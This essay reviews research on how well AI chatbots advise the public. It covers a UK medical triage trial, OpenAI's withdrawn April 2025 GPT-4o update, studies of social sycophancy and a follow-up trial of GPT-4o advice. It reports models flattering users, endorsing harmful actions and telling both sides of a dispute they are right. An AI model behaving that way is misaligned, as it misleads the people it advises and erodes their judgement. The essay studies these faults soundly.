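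For the rest, Ruth could write her own rubric and assign the points before she reads any replies. This would stop her from changing her standards to suit the reply she likes best. But she can only list what she knows to look for. If she has never heard that resigning could affect her right to unemployment benefit, she won't give any points for mentioning it. She should therefore ask someone who knows about employment to check her list first.

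## Medical advice in the hands of the public

HealthBench scores a model's reply, but a patient also has to describe the problem first and then decide what to do about the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested both steps in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Three models nearly always named a relevant condition when the researchers gave them a full description of an illness. People who used the same models named one only about a third of the time, less often than people who looked for answers in their usual way.

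### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Each scenario included unnecessary details, so participants had to pick out what mattered. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed which of five levels of care was best for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case.

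The trial ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024. Participants came from Prolific, the site that *When AI Gives Advice* used to find its judges, and earned £2.25 each. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, no chatbot. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. The trial continued until every group had produced 600 responses.

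Participants answered two questions about which health service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. The first answer had to match the doctors' choice exactly, so calling an ambulance was wrong if the doctors had chosen A&E. The second was correct if it included at least one condition from the four doctors' combined list, even if the participant also named wrong ones.

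### What the participants decided

The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to each model, 600 times in all.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

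The control group's 47% comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. The control group's figure for level of care is an estimate from the paper's statistical tests.

The control group named relevant conditions more often than the users of each of the three models, and each difference was statistically significant. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). It was also better at naming the more serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

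None of the three chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right level of care. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43.0% of the time (±2.0 percentage points), compared with 20% for random guessing. The margin of error on the difference between any two groups is nearly six points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

Press summaries often blur these two results. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that chatbot users did no better than the control group on either question. This is true and matches the paper's own summary, but it omits that chatbot users did significantly worse on one. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports the deficit. VentureBeat overstates it by calling the control group 76% more likely to name the right condition. That figure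 compares odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 47% of the control group succeeded, the odds ratio implies that about 33.5% of chatbot users did, which makes the control group about 40% more likely to succeed.

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the study, warns that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. The trial supports her warning, but it gives little reason to think a search engine is safer for deciding where to seek care. People in every group chose the wrong level of care more than half the time and tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

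The fall from about 95% to a third may also exaggerate how much accuracy was lost when people used the model. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may have listed more, which would give it a better chance of including a correct one. The comparison with the control group is fairer because people wrote both sets of answers.

### Where the advice went missing

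A chatbot user could fail to name a relevant condition because the model never suggested one, or because the user left out one that it had suggested. The researchers searched the conversations to see how often each happened. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, each with a margin of about six points. On average, about 69% of conversations contained a relevant condition, compared with 95% when the model had the whole scenario. But fewer than 35% of users put one in their final answer.

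*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) attributes the trial's gap largely to users' difficulty in giving the models enough context. These figures suggest that the second step accounts for at least as much of it. Even if no user thought of a condition without help, about half of those who had received a correct suggestion did not include it.

Part of the reason is that the models mixed correct suggestions with wrong ones. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users named at the end, 38.7% were correct. If users had picked from the models' suggestions at random, they would have been right about 34% of the time, so they could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad.

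Of the three models, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions in their answers. The differences between models are small enough to be due to chance. Still, ranking the models by their replies could have produced a different order from ranking them by what users decided.

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), the model suggested indigestion.

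The Star, reprinting a New York Times article, attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. But the 16 conversations are those with an incomplete first message, which is not the same as user error, because a patient can't be expected to know which details a doctor would want.

The models also made errors. In two conversations, the model's first suggestion was correct, but it added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". A model gave one participant in the UK part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

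Some users made it harder for the model to help by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Two seemed to have trusted the model as they would a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better, including one with the kidney-stone scenario who noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right answer.

### Two descriptions of one headache

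Two participants given the brain-haemorrhage scenario used GPT-4o. One wrote about "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark, quiet room, water and painkillers. The other reported the same three symptoms but had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to an emergency room because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

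Andrew Bean, the paper's lead author, told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences". But the word "suddenly" matters medically, because a severe headache that comes on suddenly is a well-known sign of bleeding around the brain. A model should respond to it, just as Ruth's chatbot should respond if she mentions that her job is making her ill.

GPT-4o's first reply was at fault because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are themselves reasons to worry about a severe headache, and the model did not ask how the pain had begun. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the reporter points out that resting in a dark room could kill someone with this condition.

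Each conversation happened only once, so some of the difference between the replies may be due to chance, as in the financial tests.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 such questions from MedQA, a widely used collection, on the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

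The writer of an exam question has already chosen the relevant symptoms and put them in medical language, and a multiple-choice format includes the correct answer among the options. A high score shows that a model can interpret a good description, but the trial's participants had to produce the description themselves.

Simulated patients seem more promising because they have to hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in place of the human participants. They gave it a scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and asked it to use plain language and consult one of the three models. They ran ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, 300 in all.

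| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | 60.7% ± 5.5 | 57.3% ± 5.6 |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients did better than people, but were much worse at naming conditions than the models alone. Some information can evidently get lost in a conversation even when both sides are language models.

A test that is too optimistic could still be useful if the scenarios that were easiest in the test were also easiest for people. The researchers checked this by comparing the accuracy of simulated patients and people on each scenario. If simulated patients predicted people's accuracy perfectly, people would score ten points higher on a scenario where simulated patients scored ten points higher. For choosing the level of care, people scored only two or three points higher, and for naming conditions there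 was no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even their upper limits fall well short of a perfect match.

The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right level of care either all ten times or never. Ten copies of GPT-4o probably describe the symptoms in much the same way, whereas real people given the same scenario will leave out different details, and some may stop reading after the first paragraph. GPT-4o also still has its medical knowledge when a prompt tells it to forget it.

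Researchers still use simulated users, mainly because people are expensive and hard to recruit. *Ask or Answer* (2026), which tests ways of correcting health misinformation, gives this reason. In that study, people rated how faithfully each simulated user kept to its assigned beliefs and health knowledge. These ratings are a sensible check that the simulation follows its instructions, but they can't show whether a real person with those beliefs would have typed the same messages.

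### When an expert writes the prompt

A doctor who demonstrates a medical chatbot avoids both of the problems the participants had. She knows to mention that symptoms started suddenly, and if the reply lists three conditions, she can recognise the right one. In the longer version of the Times article, CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, says that choosing what to tell the chatbot takes "a lot of cognitive magic and experience".

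Her demonstration can be honest and still mislead a layperson who plans to use the same chatbot. It supports the claim that the model can give good advice to someone who describes the case as a doctor would. Showing 100 such replies would support a claim about how often it does so, but only for prompts written by experts.

The same problem can arise outside medicine. Suppose an employment lawyer tests Ruth's chatbot and mentions that Ruth's employer paid for a course last year. The chatbot warns that she may have to repay the fee if she resigns. Ruth would not get this warning if she didn't think to mention the course. She might also get the warning as the sixth of eight points and overlook it.

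In a more realistic informal test, someone other than the expert would use the chatbot. The lawyer could describe a situation in writing, decide in advance what the best decision would be, and give the description to a few friends who know nothing about employment law. Each friend would consult the chatbot in their own words. The lawyer would then score their decisions and compare them with those of other friends who had used a search engine.

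### How far the result applies today

Ethan Goh, who leads a medical AI research network at Stanford, objects that the participants were asking about made-up illnesses. Someone in pain knows where it hurts without reading a description, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully than a participant paid £2.25, but a frightened person may write less clearly. The control group also had invented symptoms, so the objection casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the comparison between groups. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found that real users may also omit context without meaning to and get misleading replies as a result.

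The Decoder adds that participants used the models through the researchers' own chat window rather than the ordinary ChatGPT product. The researchers did not include the standing instructions a company might add to make a chatbot ask more questions. They also did not test any models with a thinking mode. Both choices could have made the chatbots less helpful than the best products already available in 2024.

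The age of the models is a more serious limitation. All three have successors, and OpenAI told the Times that it had phased out the tested model. It said its newer models were significantly better at health questions and made far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations, according to internal data. It also said current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

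On their own, the models already named conditions with about 95% accuracy, so better medical knowledge could not have raised that figure much. It could have improved their advice on the level of care more, since that advice was right only 56.3% of the time even with the full scenario. More follow-up questions could help users supply missing details, though even a sixfold increase from a very low rate might leave the rate low. The questions would not necessarily help a user choose between a correct suggestion and two wrong ones. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

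As of October 2026, no one seems to have repeated the trial with newer models and human participants. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how newer models respond to a poor description. On 28 July 2026, the researchers tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's then-current chat model on four cases that began with vague, harmless-sounding messages. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three companies have since released newer models.

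One message read "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Later messages showed that the patient had diabetes, had skipped insulin and was breathing abnormally, which can indicate a life-threatening emergency. None of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illnesses or medication. When the researchers tried the same message in ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, the reply included a question about major medical conditions. But the reply was long and began with advice about sips of water and bland food, and the question came at the end, so a sick person might have stopped reading before reaching it.

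A short instruction to ask the most important questions first reduced the number of replies with premature advice from nine to none, but it did not reliably make the models ask for the decisive facts. The test was small, with one run per case, and the patients were scripted or simulated. Early self-care advice can also be safe, and even without the instruction, the models corrected eight of the nine dangerous plans that patients mentioned later.

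*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, with 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of emergencies, the product recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department, though it handled classic emergencies such as strokes correctly.

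Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blame the test for these failures. The test made the chatbot choose one of four letters and prevented it from asking questions, restrictions that no ordinary user would impose. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2, to support their argument. Exam-style questions made the models look better than they were when Bean's participants used them, but a similar format may have made ChatGPT Health look worse than it is, so neither kind of test replaces watching people use the product.

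*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a basic chatbot with two versions of one designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Its participants were real users, drawn from 5,960 US adults who were offered the study through the Google Health App. Users of the specialised versions more often felt prepared, confident about what to ask and willing to use the tool again. Clinicians also rated those conversations as more comprehensive. But every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether any of the chatbots was better than a search engine or a list on paper.

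People can also feel prepared without making a better decision. A September 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that research on self-diagnosis with chatbots had mostly measured what people intended to do, not what they did. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at working out what was wrong and no better at deciding where to go for help.

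## Agreeable advice and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months after the medical trial ended, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in tests. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The updated model also encouraged users' doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company missed the problem before release.

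### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write replies, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

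OpenAI then tested the new version with offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. So did those of an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of ordinary users and compared their ratings and habits with other users'. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

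Experienced staff at OpenAI also did long vibe checks, and some of them reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against the update's good results, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

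Users had little warning that the model had become more agreeable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the company had announced better memory, stronger maths and science, and a more "intuitive" model. Someone who tried the new version on a few equations could easily have missed the change in its advice.

OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But according to a New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's behaviour did call the update sycophantic, and managers released it anyway because users came back more often. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements than to the testers' impressions.

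### What the testers' impressions are worth

This is good evidence for informal judgement. A person talking with a model can notice faults that nobody thought to measure with a fixed test. Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust its automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

But unlike most people who try a chatbot on a few questions, the testers design models for a living and know OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. They had probably also used earlier versions enough to notice a change. However, people who are used to a fault may not see it as one, and The Decoder notes that the version OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too.

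We also don't know how often such impressions are wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, but it has not reported how many of them felt "off" to a tester. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones. If they also feel uneasy about 30% of the sound ones, only 23% of their warnings will concern a faulty update. If they feel uneasy about 5% of the sound ones, that share rises to 64%. The public heard about this warning because the update went badly, and companies rarely publish long explanations of warnings that turned out to be wrong.

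A warning based on impressions can justify another week of testing even if such warnings are usually wrong, because a delay does little harm compared with a bad release to 500 million weekly users. OpenAI promised to let such impressions block future releases, even when its measurements look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

The numbers from the A/B test were partly human judgements, from people who had read a reply and pressed a button, so the episode was not only a conflict between human judgement and numbers. Those users were rating advice and praise addressed to themselves, while the testers were judging how the model behaved.

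### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models take the user's side and how this affects people. The researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The tests ran from March to August 2025, according to a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the withdrawn update. Their makers have since released newer models.

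| Prompts | Models endorsed the action | People endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 open requests for advice | about 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the writer | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions | 47% | no comparison |

The study's headline result is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since the gaps in the first two rows are 48 and 51 points and a relative increase from zero is undefined. If so, the models endorsed actions in the first set more than twice as often as people did.

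The rates cover only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action. Most replies to the open requests did neither, leaving a median of 885 out of 3,027 per model. The researchers reported the same pattern when they counted the remaining replies in other ways.

They then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. One also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

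Participants answered on seven-point scales. The table shows the estimated difference that an agreeing reply made, compared with a disagreeing one:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
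| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants who read an agreeing reply were 10% to 28% less willing to repair the conflict by apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. Yet they rated the reply's quality 9% to 15% higher, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

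Participants rated the agreeing and disagreeing models as equally objective (Stanford, 2026), so few seem to have noticed why they liked the approving replies. This may be partly because the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and instead justified the users' behaviour in neutral, academic language.

The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chats, the disagreeing model had instructions to treat the participant's actions as "morally unacceptable", although the conflicts were ambiguous and the participant may have done nothing wrong. The difference in ratings could therefore reflect annoyance at unfair criticism as well as pleasure at approval. A model that disagreed tactfully would probably have received higher ratings than this one did.

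### How a worse reply can win

The experiments expose a problem with any informal test in which the person advised is also the judge. When Ruth rates a reply, her rating depends partly on how good the advice is and partly on whether it takes her side. As a simple model:

rating = quality + bonus for agreement

Suppose Ruth told their parents that her brother had lost his job, and he is furious because he had wanted to tell them himself. She asks two chatbots whether she did anything wrong. Chatbot A tells her that she acted out of concern and should wait for him to calm down. Chatbot B tells her that the news was his to share, and suggests a short apology. Imagine that a panel of sensible people who had heard both sides would give A's advice 4.4 out of 7 and B's 5.0. If agreement is worth 0.9 points to Ruth, as in the second experiment, she will reverse the order:

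| Reply | Quality | Bonus for agreement | Ruth's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she did nothing wrong | 4.4 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| B: she should apologise | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

If the bonus were 0.46, as in the live chats, A would score 4.86 and B would narrowly win. The worse reply wins when the bonus for agreement is larger than the difference in quality. Agreement therefore matters most when two chatbots are about equally good, which is also when people most need a test to choose between them.

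Asking more questions does not solve this. If A sides with Ruth in nine disputes out of ten and B in five out of ten, A's average advantage from agreement is

0.9 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.36 points

The advantage will be 0.36 whether she asks 20 questions or 20,000. OpenAI's A/B test had the same weakness, and testing more users would not have fixed it.

Ruth can't fix her ratings by deducting points from every reply that agrees with her, because sometimes she is right. A chatbot that always found fault with her would be no better an adviser than one that always agreed. If her manager harasses her and a chatbot tells her she has good reason to leave, the advice is good partly because it agrees with her.

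The bonus for agreement is also unlikely to be removed by two of the controls that help with other biases: blinding raters to who wrote a reply, and editing out a chatbot's warm tone. In the second experiment, participants gave lower ratings to replies they believed an AI had written, but agreement influenced them just as much. In the first experiment, tone made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends.

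Wilberg's scores for advice on his own life plans are open to the same bias, though he had at least asked for improvements.

The same bias can get into the models. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined preference datasets, which are collections of replies that people have compared and that developers use in training, and found that they also favoured sycophantic replies. If a company trains a model on such ratings and then tests it with more of them, its scores may rise as the model becomes more agreeable.

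### Is Reddit too harsh a baseline?

Critics have questioned the comparison between models and people. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* objects that the human data came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where commenters tend to be argumentative. If so, the models may have looked sycophantic partly because the people were unusually harsh. Meng's *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to the journal that published the study, also questions its methods and interpretation.

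In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots in several roles and expect a different amount of agreement in each. They chose outsiders with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because many users see AI as a neutral source. Their results also held when they used paid online workers instead. They leave open how friends or relatives would compare.

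The objection does make the exact figures less reliable. The 0% in the second row of the table is an especially unfair measure of human behaviour, because the researchers chose disputes in which the top comment blamed the writer. Other people reading the same posts would surely have excused some of the writers. But Reddit's norms can't explain the whole gap, because models also affirmed people more often than human advisers did in a later comparison of live conversations.

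The finding about ratings hardly depends on Reddit users' judgments. Participants were randomly assigned to get an agreeing reply or not, and those who got one rated it higher in all three experiments, including the one about their own conflicts. It is less certain whether agreement did any harm. If Reddit users were too quick to blame the people in the imagined disputes, some participants who felt no need to apologise may have been right. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts.

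### Asking from the other side

Ruth can do a quick check that needs no human baseline by describing the quarrel again in a new chat, this time as her brother. If the chatbot tells her that she did nothing wrong, but tells "him" that she was in the wrong and he has every right to be furious, it is agreeing with whoever is asking.

Klem and Peters (2026) ran this check in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using 1,000 disputes with each of four models: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All four now have successors. In one version of the published example, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asked whether she was wrong to go out for a "much-needed night" with colleagues. A model told each of them that they were not in the wrong.

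In DeepSeek's ordinary app, the model told both sides they were not at fault in 43% of disputes. At that rate, someone who tried five disputes (ten prompts) would have a 94% chance of seeing this at least once. When the researchers repeated the check three times in the apps, 91.4% of the disputes gave the same result each time. A single attempt is therefore more informative here than in many of the tests described earlier. However, these models could answer only that the writer was or was not at fault, and longer replies would probably vary more.

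Ruth should run the check in the app she normally uses. Most researchers test models through an API, a connection for programmers that can bypass the instructions and features a company adds to its app. DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82.3% of disputes through the API, nearly twice its rate in the app, while ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher in the app. A model's published score may therefore be a poor guide to how the chatbot of the same name behaves.

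Clearing both sides can be right. Two people can quarrel without either having done anything wrong, and a second version of the story may contain facts that the first left out. The phrase "much-needed night" makes the mother more sympathetic, for example. To change only the asker, Ruth should write down the facts once, including those her brother would mention, and use them in both prompts. She should also switch off the chatbot's memory, because the first conversation may otherwise affect the second answer.

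A model can also pass this check and still give flattering advice about something other than a dispute. If Ruth asks whether to spend her savings on opening a café, she has no opposing party to impersonate, but she could ask about the plan as if it were a friend's. Klem and Peters cite earlier work in which models' agreement depended on whether a prompt began "I believe" or "They believe", so this change may be enough to alter the reply.

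Asking for honest criticism is less dependable. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that changing the prompt did not easily reduce some kinds of sycophancy. A chatbot told to criticise can also find fault with a good plan, so a harsher reply may be no better informed.

A reply that leaves out the other person's side is a warning sign, and Ruth can look for it without writing another prompt. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person in the situation or consider that person's view of it. Chatbot A's reply about the quarrel discussed Ruth's good intentions and told her to wait, but did not address why her brother might have wanted to break the news himself.

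## What people do after taking advice, and how they fare

To find out whether advice has helped people, researchers have to contact them again once they have had time to act on it. Luettgau and colleagues did this in a randomised trial with 2,302 adults in the UK. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

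Participants came from Prolific and broadly matched the UK census. In the first session, between 3 and 10 July 2025, they filled in questionnaires about their mood and well-being, chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), and answered 16 questions about that part of their lives. They then talked for 20 minutes with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came long before the update that made the model flatter users and that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o.

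The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. In eight of them, GPT-4o discussed a problem from the area the participant had chosen. These groups covered every combination of whether GPT-4o's instructions emphasised safety, whether they asked for specific steps or general advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth group, the control, GPT-4o talked with participants about a hobby or interest.

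About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

Giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The 95% interval for this effect runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the effect could be negligible. The researchers think it could be larger in ordinary use, because a chatbot that remembers many conversations would know far more about its user. The other two instructions made no detectable difference.

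Participants seemed much more likely to use the advice than those in the medical trial, who often left a model's correct suggestion out of their answers. But the medical participants had to pick the right diagnosis from several, while someone given five suggestions for sleeping better can try the easiest one and truthfully say they followed the advice.

People were only somewhat more cautious about serious problems. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. The researchers also used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each conversation's main recommendation was. These stakes had no detectable effect on whether people followed it, although most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems.

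### Harmful replies that nobody saw

To protect participants, the researchers trained a small language model to check every reply before anyone saw it, using thousands of examples graded by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. When the checker flagged a reply, GPT-4o wrote another. The researchers later read the flagged replies and concluded that 0.09% of all GPT-4o's replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the checker, 22 participants (about 1%) would have seen at least one such reply. This percentage is higher because each conversation contained many replies.

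Both figures may be too low, because the researchers did not read the replies that the checker passed. In tests, the checker was 96% accurate at telling safe advice from harmful advice, but the researchers had first removed examples on which the experts' grades differed too much. The experts had often disagreed, so the removed examples were probably difficult to judge.

These results describe GPT-4o with a filter that ordinary users did not have. The researchers warn against concluding that AI advice is safe in general.

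### What the hobby group adds

Three in four people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said they acted on its advice. Most of the hobby group also said they followed the advice they got, such as which game to try next. Some people may follow suggestions readily whatever the subject, and others may say yes because they think the researchers want them to. Either tendency would raise the figure in both groups, so the 16-point gap between them is a better measure of what discussing a personal problem added than the three-in-four figure.

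The gap may also exist because the conversations about problems contained more advice, and a person given more suggestions is more likely to follow at least one.

The hobby group is even more useful for interpreting the results on well-being. The researchers combined the answers to about ten questionnaires into one score, on which a point is roughly one standard deviation. The table shows differences in how much this score changed from its starting level, with 95% intervals:

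| Comparison | Right after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Advice groups against hobby group | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalised advice against hobby group | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| People who followed advice against people who did not | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| The same comparison within the hobby group | +0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

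According to the paper's summary, receiving personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being". The first row shows only that people who received advice felt worse than people who had talked about hobbies. The researchers also report that the conversations temporarily made people feel better, so the advice groups may have improved less rather than become worse off. The difference had almost disappeared by the follow-up.

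The third row shows that people who followed GPT-4o's advice improved more than people who did not, and were more likely to say that it had made them feel better. This is weak evidence for the advice, because people who followed advice about a hobby showed at least as large an advantage. The followers were also ahead right after the conversation, before they had time to act on the advice. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better, even if the suggestions contribute nothing.

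Comparison with the hobby group also helps in interpreting individual cases of harm. In each group, about 6% to 8% of participants had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. That is about 115 to 155 of the roughly 1,950 people in the advice groups who returned. Any of them could have truthfully told a journalist that they had asked an AI for advice and felt worse within three weeks. But symptoms worsened at a similar rate in the hobby group, so the trial gives no reason to blame the advice.

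However, every participant talked to a chatbot, so if 20 minutes of conversation with GPT-4o helps or harms people equally whatever the subject, the trial could not have detected it. The claim in the paper's title that AI advice "does not improve" well-being is therefore broader than the evidence. The trial shows that advice was no better for well-being than a chat about hobbies. People who talked to a friend or to nobody might have felt better or worse than both groups.

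### What three weeks can show

The researchers relied on participants to report whether they had followed the advice, so the 75.6% figure measures what people said they did. Someone whom GPT-4o told to exercise more might say yes after one walk. Checking these reports would have been difficult, since the advice covered subjects from sleep to marriage.

Three weeks may also be too short for career advice to help, and well-being may be the wrong outcome to measure for some advice. Good advice about a sore knee might fix the knee without much effect on a score that combines sleep, mood, work and social life.

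The trial also covered only one conversation per person, and its participants were members of the general public. The most worrying reports about chatbots concern people in distress who talked to one for weeks or months, and the trial provides little evidence about them. Newer models may give better advice, but the result would change only if that advice also improved people's lives.

Participants' ratings of the advice straight after the conversation did little to predict who would follow it. People who said they intended to follow it were more likely to do so, as were people who found it surprising. Once the researchers accounted for these answers, ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not help predict who followed it. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice from conversations in which GPT-4o had flattered them more.

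### Dividing £97

A later experiment recorded people's decisions rather than relying on their accounts. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maximilian Maier and four colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. The researchers promised to divide the winner's money accordingly.

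Some participants first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced as its leading model. Others talked to another participant, and a third group decided without advice. The final sample had 572 people, about 150 of whom served as advisers.

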